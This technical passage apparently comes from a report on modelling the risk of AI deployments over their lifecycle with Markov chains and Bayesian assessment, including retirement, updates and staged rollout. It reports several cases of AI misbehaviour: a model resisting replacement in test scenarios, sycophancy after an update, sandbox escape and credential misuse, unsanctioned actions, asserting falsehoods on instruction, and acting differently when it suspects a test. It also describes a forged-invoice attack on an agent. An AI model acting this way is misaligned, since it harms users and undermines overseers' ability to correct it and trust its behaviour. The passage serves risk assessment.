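The average falls because the flawed deployments fail first and drop out of the count. If h<sub>n</sub> is the average hazard in month n and V<sub>n</sub> is the variance of the individual hazards among the deployments still unharmed, then

h<sub>n+1</sub> = h<sub>n</sub> − V<sub>n</sub> / (1 − h<sub>n</sub>).

If each deployment's own hazard is constant, the average hazard among those still running falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards. A variance can't be negative, so the average never rises, and it stays level only if all the deployments have the same hazard.

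The cause of the fall in hazard affects what the company should do. If the product has improved, a customer who installs it in month 13 starts with the lower hazard of 0.38%. If only the mix of deployments has changed, that customer starts at 0.59%, as earlier customers did. In that case waiting doesn't make any deployment safer, and the company would do better to look for the badly set-up tenth of deployments, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the harm in the first year.

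A chain with a single normal state can reproduce the falling average if the analyst lowers the probability of harm each month, but it would then be wrong for new customers who start on the later matrices. A chain with two normal states, one sound and one flawed, and no moves between them is right for both existing and new customers.

This kind of depletion occurs only if a failure removes the deployment from the count. If the deployment resumes unchanged after a failure, the flawed tenth stays in the sample and the average remains at 0.59 failures per hundred deployment-months. Records of repeated failures are therefore better evidence of improvement than records of first failures.

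### Disengagements of self-driving cars

California's records of self-driving tests contain repeated failures of this kind. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode and the human driver takes over, as Zheng and colleagues explain. The car normally goes on being tested afterwards. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. For company m in month t, they modelled the count as a Poisson variable with mean

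exp(α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>m</sub>t) × miles driven.

A negative β<sub>m</sub> means fewer disengagements per mile as the months pass. The intervals below follow from their estimates and standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
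| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise's rate fell by about four-fifths over the two years. Pony AI's fell even faster, though that estimate is based on only 43 events. Zoox showed no trend, but it had driven so little that this is little evidence of a constant rate.

A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice the mean, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the routes changed. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard error of Waymo's β is 0.011, and the estimate of −0.021 looks like a weak improvement. Allowing for the extra variation raises the standard error to 0.016, and the trend is then statistically indistinguishable from zero. In such cases, Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress.

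Waymo still had the lowest rate of the four, so a company with no clear trend may be ahead of one that is improving quickly. However, the companies may have driven on very different roads, and a change of fleet or route could produce a trend within one company even if its software did not improve. Disengagements are also a poor proxy for serious harm, because they depend on when the driver or the car ends autonomous driving, and they miss dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupts. The figures are organised by calendar month rather than by the age of a release, so they show reliability growth during testing, not how the hazard changes after a product goes on sale.

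### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a clear starting date because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize them. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of only 60 devices. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 were for delay or loss of function.

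Seventy-nine of the recalls, or 43%, came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route. That percentage partly reflects the age of the sample, since a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its third year. It also counts repeated recalls of the same device separately. The survival estimates avoid both problems. They put the share of devices with no recall at 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. These figures imply that 3.4% of devices were first recalled in year one, about 1.6% a year in years two and three, and 0.9% a year in years four and five.

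The hazard of a first recall therefore falls by almost three-quarters. But devices leave the count after their first recall, and higher-risk devices tend to leave earlier. This depletion could explain some or all of the fall. Devices with no reported clinical validation, for example, had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the date of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds.

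Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, allowed for differences between devices. They followed 903 devices. Companies recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Their Weibull model lets the hazard rise, fall or stay constant with age, and multiplies it by a factor for each characteristic of the device. For a typical device with a clinical study and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall was 0.31% by 30 days, 0.93% by 90 days, 1.84% by 180 days and 3.69% by a year. These estimates rise almost in a straight line, which means the hazard was nearly constant during the first year.

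The two studies fit the idea that recalls concentrate early because some devices are worse from the start, not because the average device gets better, but they don't prove it. The one-year estimate of 3.69% has an interval from 1.15% to 12.67%, and the Weibull model could miss a brief early peak because it fits one smooth curve to the whole record. Ren and colleagues also count problem reports received after authorization among a device's characteristics, and nobody could have used those reports to predict its risk on the first day. A recall date shows when a company acted, and the fault may have existed for months before then. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

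For an AI company, these results support using separate states or separate chains for tested and untested deployments. A single release matrix for all of them would overstate the risk of some and understate the risk of others.

### Two exits from service

At the end of service, a deployment can leave the chain by safe retirement or by serious harm. Suppose that in each month of the retirement phase a running system causes serious harm with probability h, and the company completes its retirement with probability r. Otherwise the system is in the same position a month later. The probability H that harm comes first therefore satisfies

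H = h + (1 − h − r)H, so H = h / (h + r).

The probability of safe retirement is r / (h + r). If h is 2% and r is 30%, harm comes first in 6.3% of cases. If r is only 10%, it comes first in 16.7%, although the system is no more dangerous in any one month. If the probabilities change from month to month, the total is

H = Σ<sub>n</sub> h<sub>n</sub> (1 − h<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>)…(1 − h<sub>n−1</sub> − r<sub>n−1</sub>),

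which adds up, over the months, the chance that the system is still running and then causes harm.

An analyst who leaves out the safe exit will greatly overestimate the probability of harm. With h at 2% and r at 30%, that probability is 6.2% over twelve months. Without the safe exit, it would be 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>, or 21.5%, which is the risk for a company that never retires the system.

If the system can be normal or degraded, each condition has its own equation. Suppose that each month a normal system causes harm with probability 0.005, retires with probability 0.40 and becomes degraded with probability 0.055. For a degraded one, the probability of harm is 0.10, of retirement 0.15 and of repair 0.20. If x and y are the chances that a normal and a degraded system eventually cause harm, then

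x = 0.005 + 0.54x + 0.055y
y = 0.10 + 0.20x + 0.55y.

The solution is x = 4.0% and y = 24.0%. A degraded system is more dangerous each month and takes longer to leave.

When a provider announces a shutdown date, r is zero until that date, so the length of the notice determines the exposure. At a hazard of 2% a month, the chance of harm is 4% over two months and about 11% over six. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can also move faster when safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's minimum is 60 days. Shorter notice reduces exposure to the old system's hazard, but it is often worse for the software that depends on that system.

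### Forced migration

When a provider retires a model that runs only on its own servers, all the software that still calls it fails on the same day. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how developers cope, using public code changes on GitHub that moved applications away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The timing analysis covers 3,933 such changes. Two coders checked a sample of 300, and Kim corrected the estimates to account for changes that weren't real migrations.

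Developers made an estimated 82% of the migrations after the shutdown date, but not all of the applications involved had been broken in the meantime. Among the late migrations that the coders judged genuine, 40% were repairs to a live service, 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% were edits to tidy model lists. Only 27% of the late fixes came within a month of shutdown.

Most failures were obvious because requests returned an error, which counts as a suspension in a chain for the dependent application. In about 8% of genuine migrations, however, the application had failed silently, for example by returning an empty result or a stock answer. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A silent failure puts the application in the degraded state, and the consequences depend on what the application does. An approval check that returned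 "approved" whenever its model was unavailable could let through the payments it was supposed to stop.

Longer notice appears to reduce late migration. For three Anthropic models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 86% and 98% of migrations came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. But developers had to write new code to replace the whole Assistants API interface, which may have made them plan ahead. Longer notice also doesn't always prevent delay, since developers were late in 97% of migrations from one OpenAI preview model that had 183 days' notice.

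The amount of work varied much more than the timing. Applications that only sent prompts to the model needed a median of 6 new lines of code, while those built on a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further for its own task, needed 693. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base models, so the customer may have to repeat the training as well as change the code. Only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's full set mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, so many developers seem to have replaced the model without measuring how the new one behaved, although some may have tested it elsewhere.

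Kim's data cover only public projects whose developers made a change, which leaves out private software and applications that nobody repaired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) gives an inside view of a company with more than a dozen products, which has had to replace a retired model about every twelve months in every product that used it, with little time to test each product by hand.

### People who rely on a model

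In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the company temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a creative professional who had built a business around GPT-4o and called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. These posts document distress and lost work, but they can't be used to estimate a rate, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

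Users also said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship five times on each of three OpenAI models. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores barely differed between GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini. The score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The differences were larger in some conversations. When a child disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early turns, and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, the score for safe advice fell from 9.68 to 7.64.

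Moving a user from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini would thus reduce one danger and increase another. A chain can represent this only if each kind of harm has its own absorbing state. The scores are not probabilities of harm, and GPT-5-mini was not the only possible successor. When OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it would remove one version of GPT-4o from its API, its *Deprecations* recommended a GPT-5.1 chat model as the replacement.

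### Hazards without a record

The recorded harms of retirement are broken software, wrong answers, lost work and distress. Other harms are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

Staff may pay less attention to a system they are about to close. Liu and Sun make this point about satellites but offer no measurements. In the AI industry, Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, so a weakness found at this stage may remain until retirement, like many of the late faults in the twelve-month example.

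Reduced monitoring would also hide its own effects. If the hazard doubles while staff notice half the share of harms they did before, the number of logged harms stays the same. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) notes that NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework, asks organizations to cover decommissioning in their monitoring plans. The paper also cites research from 2022 in which only 2% of large companies reported keeping an AI incident log. Without a log, a company cannot compare retirement with normal operation.

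A model might act against its replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, lists this among the risks of retiring models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It mostly used ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. These results are a reason to limit a model's permissions before telling it about a shutdown, though they don't show that any actual retirement has caused harm.

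None of this evidence supplies a monthly probability of serious harm, so an analyst who needs one has to rely on expert judgment.

### Retired models that still run

A provider's retirement date doesn't always end a customer's exposure, so the assumption behind an absorbing "retired" state, that use has ended, can be wrong. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paid users could still talk to it and developers could get access on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so it can make them available again.

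Published weights are different because the developer cannot shut the model down. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run it on their own computers, copy it and pass it on. The developer can delete the original, stop issuing fixes and change the terms for new users, but none of these steps stops a copy that is already running. Each copy has its own owner, hazard and retirement date.

The formula for competing exits still applies to a single copy, but r is now the rate at which owners abandon their copies. If owners abandon 2% of the copies each month and the monthly hazard is 0.1%, the chance that a copy causes serious harm before its owner abandons it is 0.001 / 0.021, or 4.8%. For a thousand copies, the expected number of serious harms is about 48, and the developer's announcement would not change this number unless it persuaded owners to stop sooner. The developer may not know how many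 copies there are, in which case it can't calculate the total.

### Risk that moves to the successor

When a customer moves to a new model, the chain for the old deployment ends in a safe exit, but the work continues and can still go wrong. Most customers make such a move. Among the migrations in Kim's data that named a destination, about 70% stayed with the same provider, usually on the recommended successor, 8% moved to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider.

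Take the old deployment that has a 6.3% chance of causing harm before retirement. Suppose its successor goes through the first eight months of the twelve-month example, two of release and six of operation, with a 5.3% chance of harm. The customer's total risk is

0.063 + 0.937 × 0.053 ≈ 0.112, or 11.2%.

Neither deployment's chain contains this figure, because the old chain stops at 6.3% and the new one starts with a customer who has had no accident.

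The omission can lead to a bad decision. If the company counts only harm from the old deployment, shutting it down today always looks best, because that reduces its remaining risk to zero. But the customer would then face a 5.3% risk from the successor over the next eight months, compared with 2.8% if the old system had continued in its settled state, with a hazard of 0.36% a month. A successor with a lower hazard could still be the better choice over several years, and the old model may become more dangerous once its fixes stop.

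To compare these plans, the analyst has to follow the customer's task instead of the model. In a chain that follows the task, retiring the old model moves the task into the successor's release phase, and the only safe exit is the end of the task. The matrix linking the two deployments should send some customers to the successor's degraded state, because their old prompts and error handling may not suit the new model.

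## Updates and the evidence they inherit

A provider can change a model without changing the product's name, and the change may alter the failure rate. A company with a long record of safe operation then has to decide how much of that record applies to the new version.

### What an update changes in the chain

An update can move deployments between states on the day it arrives. For example, 1,000 deployments of the invoice agent might include 950 normal and 50 degraded, all following the monthly operation matrix from the twelve-month example. The update repairs 30 of the degraded deployments but breaks the approval check in 95 of the normal ones. A linking matrix represents these changes as a 0.6 probability of moving from degraded to normal and a 0.1 probability of moving from normal to degraded. The monthly operation matrix stays the same for later months.

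An update can also leave every deployment in its current state but change the transition matrix from then on. Suppose it doubles the monthly probability that a normal deployment causes serious harm, from 0.002 to 0.004. The expected number of serious harms in each month is as follows.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Update moves deployments | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
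| Update changes the matrix | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The broken approval checks do most of their damage immediately, and the extra harm fades as staff repair them. The changed matrix looks better in the first month, but it has caused more total harm by the end of the second, and the extra harm continues until someone changes the system again. An analyst with only the first month's records can't tell which has happened.

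Finally, an update can make a new kind of failure possible. Suppose the new version of the agent can edit supplier records. An attacker can now send a forged invoice that leads the agent to replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and the agent will pay the attacker at the end of each month. Between the edit and the payment, the deployment is in a condition that nobody considered when listing the states. If staff log it as normal because every approval check is working, the normal state includes both safe deployments and ones that are about to lose money. If each payment is below $10,000, the old definition of serious harm does not cover the theft.

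The new condition needs its own row and column, so a four-state matrix becomes a five-state one. The analyst can join the old and new matrices with a linking matrix that has four rows and five columns. The evidence is harder to carry over, because the old version could not edit supplier records and its logs would contain no moves into the new state however dangerous the new version was. Adding a column of zeros to the old counts gives an estimated probability of zero for those moves. Smoothing the counts doesn't help, since it gives a small number that shrinks as the old log gets longer. Even the 598 clean weeks needed to support a hazard below 0.5% would put no upper limit on the probability of the new failure.

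### Repair and retraining

Reliability engineers usually choose between two assumptions about a repair. Under "as good as new", the repaired equipment has the hazard of a new unit. Under "as bad as old", or minimal repair, it has the same hazard as just before the failure. If a pump's monthly hazard is 0.1% times its age in months, a pump that fails at 24 months returns to service with a hazard of 0.1% under the first assumption and 2.4% under the second. For repairs between these extremes, engineers assign the equipment a virtual age. A repair that halves the pump's age to 12 months leaves it with a hazard of 1.2%.

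All of these assumptions place the repaired pump on a single scale from new to old. That scale can't represent the effect of retraining an AI model when it reduces one danger and increases another. For example, retraining an invoice agent might lower its monthly chance of making an unauthorized payment from 0.3% to 0.1% but raise its monthly chance of leaking bank details from 0.1% to 0.4%. The company has fixed the fault it targeted, but the total hazard has risen from 0.4% to 0.5%. The retrained model may also be worse than any earlier version, whereas the pump's virtual age never exceeds its real age.

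OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, it released an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The update also made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One change had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial alone, so evidence about each part of an update is not enough to support a claim about the whole update.

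OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Late on April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. In a Markov chain, the rollback restores the old transition matrix, but it doesn't help a user who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

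A repair can also expose a fault that an earlier repair had hidden. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of poor answers in August and September 2025 to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One involved the code that selects each word or word fragment of an answer. In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround because the code sometimes dropped the most probable choice. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. The assumption that a repair leaves a system "as bad as old" would have been too optimistic here.

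Another of the three bugs sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. When it began on August 5, it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to get the same server next time. An analyst who models each request separately would have to include the server type in the state to preserve the Markov property.

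Model updates can have mixed results even when a provider tests them extensively. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, complying more often with system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false. A company that relied on the earlier models' record would have overestimated this one's honesty.

### From a test rate to a hazard

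The next version, Mythos 5.2, did much better than Mythos 5 in a different test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models used credentials or files from outside a test environment that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5, a separate model, in 3.3%.

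Neither percentage is a weekly hazard. To get from one to the other, the analyst needs two more probabilities: that a task in service presents such an opportunity, and that taking it leads to serious harm. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks a week, one task in 100,000 offers credentials that the agent shouldn't use, and one misuse in 50 causes serious harm. If the agent takes 39% of its opportunities, the weekly hazard is approximately

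10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.39 × 0.02 = 0.00078, or 0.078%.

At 3.1%, the hazard is 0.0062%. The hazard falls in proportion to the improvement only if the other two probabilities stay the same. If the company trusts the new version more and gives it access that makes opportunities ten times as common, and each misuse is twice as likely to do serious harm, the hazard is 0.124%, higher than before the update.

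The second of those changes is plausible for a more capable model. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability-discovery figures. A model that can find more weaknesses could do more damage on the rare occasions when it leaves its sandbox.

The same model can have very different rates of unwanted behaviour under different conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Because there were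 so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 36%. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports one category of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These two rates can't be used to rank the versions, because one is per test run and the other per completion, and they cover different behaviours.

Safeguards differ between products too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Pogorelec adds that when Fable blocks a request in either field, an older model answers it, and that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The update therefore changed how often an older model answers, as well as the new model's behaviour, so a test of Mythos 5.2 alone can't measure the update's effect on Fable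 customers.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody knows how often a model suspects a test, but if it did so in half of the scenarios and never misbehaved in those, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean 6.2% in the other half.

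The sandbox comparison is still useful because Anthropic put both versions through the same kind of test, and the drop from 39% to 3.1% is strong evidence that the newer version is less likely to take this particular opportunity. An assessor can use this evidence to support a belief that the new version is no worse in this respect, then combine that belief with records from service.

### A joint prior for the old and new versions

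Conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the worst conclusion that partly stated beliefs allow, can use this belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars before and after an update.

The analysis begins with a single version of the car. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the assessor needs to support the claim that the car's death rate per mile is no higher than p = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The developer aimed for a rate ε that is a hundred times lower than p. Before any road tests, the assessor is 90% confident (θ = 0.9) that the car has met this goal, based on its design and the checks on its safety systems. The assessor has no opinion about where the rate lies if the developer missed the goal.

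In the worst case, all the remaining 10% of belief is on a rate just above p. At a much higher rate, the car would probably have killed someone during the tests, so clean miles would soon rule it out. At any lower rate, the claim would be true. After n miles without a death, the assessor can be confident in the claim to at least

θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>].

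This confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior belief, requires 275 million. But caution does not always reduce the requirement. An assessor who is only 10% confident that the car has met the goal needs 476 million miles.

Now the developer updates the car. The old version drove n<sub>A</sub> miles without a death, and the new one has driven n<sub>B</sub>. The assessor needs a joint prior, which gives probabilities to pairs of old and new rates. Again, the assessor states only a few facts about it. The confidence that the old version met the goal is still θ, and the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one is φ. Neither rate can be below p<sub>L</sub> = 10<sup>−15</sup>, because even perfect software can't prevent every mechanical failure.

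Zhao and colleagues prove that if φ is greater than 1 − θ, the worst joint prior has only three points.

| Case | Prior probability | Old rate | New rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions meet the goal | φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε |
| Both versions just miss the claim | 1 − θ | p | p |
| The update made an excellent car worse | 1 − φ | p<sub>L</sub> | p |

The last row is the most damaging to the argument. If the old version was almost perfect, its clean record is exactly what one would expect, so the record does nothing to rule out the possibility that the update introduced a danger. To apply Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a clean record in that case. The worst-case confidence is a / (a + b + c), where

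a = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)<sup>n<sub>A</sub>+n<sub>B</sub></sup>
b = (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n<sub>A</sub>+n<sub>B</sub></sup>
c = (1 − φ)(1 − p<sub>L</sub>)<sup>n<sub>A</sub></sup>(1 − p)<sup>n<sub>B</sub></sup>.

Suppose θ is 0.9, φ is 0.99, the old version drove 69 million clean miles and the new one has not driven at all. Then a is 0.883, b is 0.047 and c is 0.010, so the confidence is 0.883 / 0.940, or 93.9%. The new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own to reach 95%. If φ is 0.8 instead, the confidence on the day of the update is 73.8%.

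The new miles required for 95% confidence depend heavily on φ. In the last column below, n<sub>A</sub> is zero, which discards the old record but keeps the assessor's beliefs.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles, with the old record | New miles, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.8 | 177 million | 194 million |

Zhao and colleagues give about 170 million for the entry of 177 million, apparently read from their graph. Their formula gives the higher figure.

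For the invoice agent, the analyst can replace miles with deployment-weeks. The claim could be that the weekly hazard is below 0.5%, and the goal a hazard a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the old version met the goal needs 151 clean deployment-weeks to support the claim, compared with 598 without any prior belief. After an update, the new version needs 41 clean deployment-weeks of its own if φ is 0.99 and 385 if φ is 0.8. If the provider updates the agent every four weeks, collecting that evidence before the next update takes 11 or 97 simultaneous deployments, compared with about 150 without any prior belief.

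### Discarding the old record or reusing it

The two simplest policies are to count all of the old record or none of it. Counting all of it means setting φ to 1, so the new version inherits the old one's 95% confidence before it has run for a week. For the GPT-4o update, this would have meant treating a year of experience with earlier versions as evidence about a model trained with a new reward signal.

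The position of Pan and colleagues is closer to discarding all earlier evidence. They hold that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change, but only for the parts that the change affects. A new line in a system prompt may not affect whether the agent's server encrypts its files, in which case old tests of the encryption remain valid. It is much harder to say which parts of the model's own behaviour a change affects.

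In the weekly example with φ at 0.99, the new version needs no clean weeks if the assessor counts the whole record, 41 if they allow for 1% doubt, 173 if they discard the record but keep the prior beliefs, and 598 if they discard those beliefs too. An assessor who demands 598 weeks for every four-week version will rarely be able to approve one, and may start making unjustified exceptions.

Zhao and colleagues discuss an apparent paradox. With φ at 0.8, an updated car needs 177 million new miles despite the old car's clean record, whereas the old car needed only 69 million from the start. The 69 million figure depends on 90% confidence that the car being assessed has met its goal. For the new version, the assessor's stated beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence, since φ + θ − 1 is 0.7. Ignoring the old car and assessing the new one afresh therefore requires fewer new miles only if the developer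 has independent grounds for 90% confidence in the new design.

A very long clean record on the old version can even count against the new one. With φ at 0.8 and 10 billion old miles, the requirement rises from 177 million new miles to 258 million. So many miles without a death make it more likely that the old car was nearly perfect, and the worst-case prior pairs a bad update only with a nearly perfect old car. Zhao and colleagues call this "too good to be true". It happens because the assessor has stated so little, and a further belief, for example about how good the old version could plausibly have been, could remove it.

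Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also look for a middle course between reusing all the earlier evidence and reusing none. Their example is a self-driving car that keeps the same software but moves from winter to summer in one city. They add a separate belief about the new conditions. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below the goal in winter, 80% confident that it is below the goal in summer, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They support the 90% figure with the share of adverse driving scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer.

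In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 clean winter scenarios support the summer claim as much as about 120 clean summer ones, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. This equivalence is doubtful because, with no winter record and 200 clean summer scenarios, the paper gives a worst-case confidence of 0.844, but a prior consistent with the stated beliefs gives 0.827. The general pattern is credible because the 10% doubt about summer remains however much the car drives in winter. The paper leaves software updates to later work, so the method does not yet cover a retrained model.

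Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of φ, which the assessor could base on the provider's history. If 2 of the last 40 updates made the agent more dangerous, 0.95 is easier to defend than 0.99, and the new version needs 158 clean weeks instead of 41. Even 0.95 would be too high for an update much larger than the previous ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one of several grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones, but lists the possibility that a model's capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale as a limitation.

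Doubt accumulates over repeated updates. Suppose a provider makes thirteen updates in a year, and the assessor is 99% confident that each is no worse than the one before. The assessor's confidence that the latest version is no worse than the first could be as low as 87%. If only the first version has a record, of 151 clean weeks, the latest needs 299 clean weeks. One alternative is to control the quality of the whole series. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) gives a test that limits the expected share of unacceptable updates among those accepted. An assessor could also count the clean weeks of the versions in between, but would then need a joint prior over the failure rates of all fourteen versions.

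### Staged rollout

Evidence from the new version itself comes only from running it, which may cause harm. A provider can limit this harm by starting with a few deployments and adding more as the failure-free record grows. Bishop and colleagues have a version of this approach for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad describe in their work on coarse driving logs. It sets the size of each stage using a conservative bound on the chance of no failures over a limited future period. Each stage without failures improves the bound, which can justify a larger next stage.

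The bound has to match the decision it supports. To decide on a rollout, the company needs the probability of harm next week, averaged over the possible values of the new hazard, not 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.5%. These two quantities have different worst-case priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for future failure-free operation of an unchanged system, and stresses that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the wrong worst-case prior always makes the result too optimistic.

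The error can be large for the invoice agent. For the assessor with 90% confidence in the old version's goal, 151 clean weeks on the old version and 99% confidence that the new one is no worse, the worst-case prior for the 0.5% claim gives an average hazard of 0.035% in the new version's first week. Under that prior, the new version's hazard is never much above 0.5%. The assessor's stated beliefs also allow a new version that is certain to cause harm in its first week. If the whole 1% of doubt is on that possibility, the average hazard is 1.1%, about thirty times as high.

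This danger shrinks quickly as the new version runs cleanly, because a version that bad would soon fail. The worst-case hazard for the next week is 1.1% before the new version has run, 0.30% after one clean deployment-week and 0.07% after ten.

If the provider updates all 200 deployments on the same day, the expected number of serious harms in the first week could be as high as 2.3. Most of this comes from a one-in-a-hundred chance that all 200 cause harm together. If the provider instead updates ten deployments, waits a week and updates the rest only if no harm has occurred, the expected number over the first two weeks is at most about 0.25 (0.11 in the trial week and 0.14 in the next). The other 190 deployments go without the new version's benefits for the trial week.

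A small first stage mainly protects against large faults. If the new version's weekly hazard is 0.5%, ten deployments still have a 95% chance of getting through the week without harm. To detect a moderate hazard, the provider has to run larger or longer stages, and it still needs all 41 clean weeks before it can claim with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 0.5%. It could meet this requirement by running the ten deployments for a little over four weeks before going further.

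The calculation also assumes that the first ten deployments are like the other 190 and that the hazard stays the same as the rollout widens. Attackers may ignore a version that few companies use and attack it once it is widely used. An unrelated change can spread a fault that was rare at first, as when Anthropic's load-balancing change greatly increased the share of misrouted requests. The provider should therefore stay able to restore the old version after the last stage, and should check the new version again after a large change in traffic.

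Staged rollout also depends on what the provider measures. OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update on a small group of users, but it measured whether they liked the answers, and people may like flattery. A longer trial with the same measure could have made the company more confident in a harmful update. Before the first stage, the provider has to decide which events will stop the rollout and make sure someone will notice them before each stage ends. A one-week stage would be too short for the agent that can edit supplier records, because the first stolen payment may not leave until the end of the month.

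## What a time-varying chain can match and what it loses

The calculations so far rely on the Markov property, which many deployments violate because customers differ in lasting ways and old faults linger unnoticed. Even so, a chain with the right transition matrix for each step gives the correct share of deployments in every state at every date, however much the real process depends on its past. But the chain's predictions for a single deployment with a known history can be wrong by a factor of four.

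### Why the totals match

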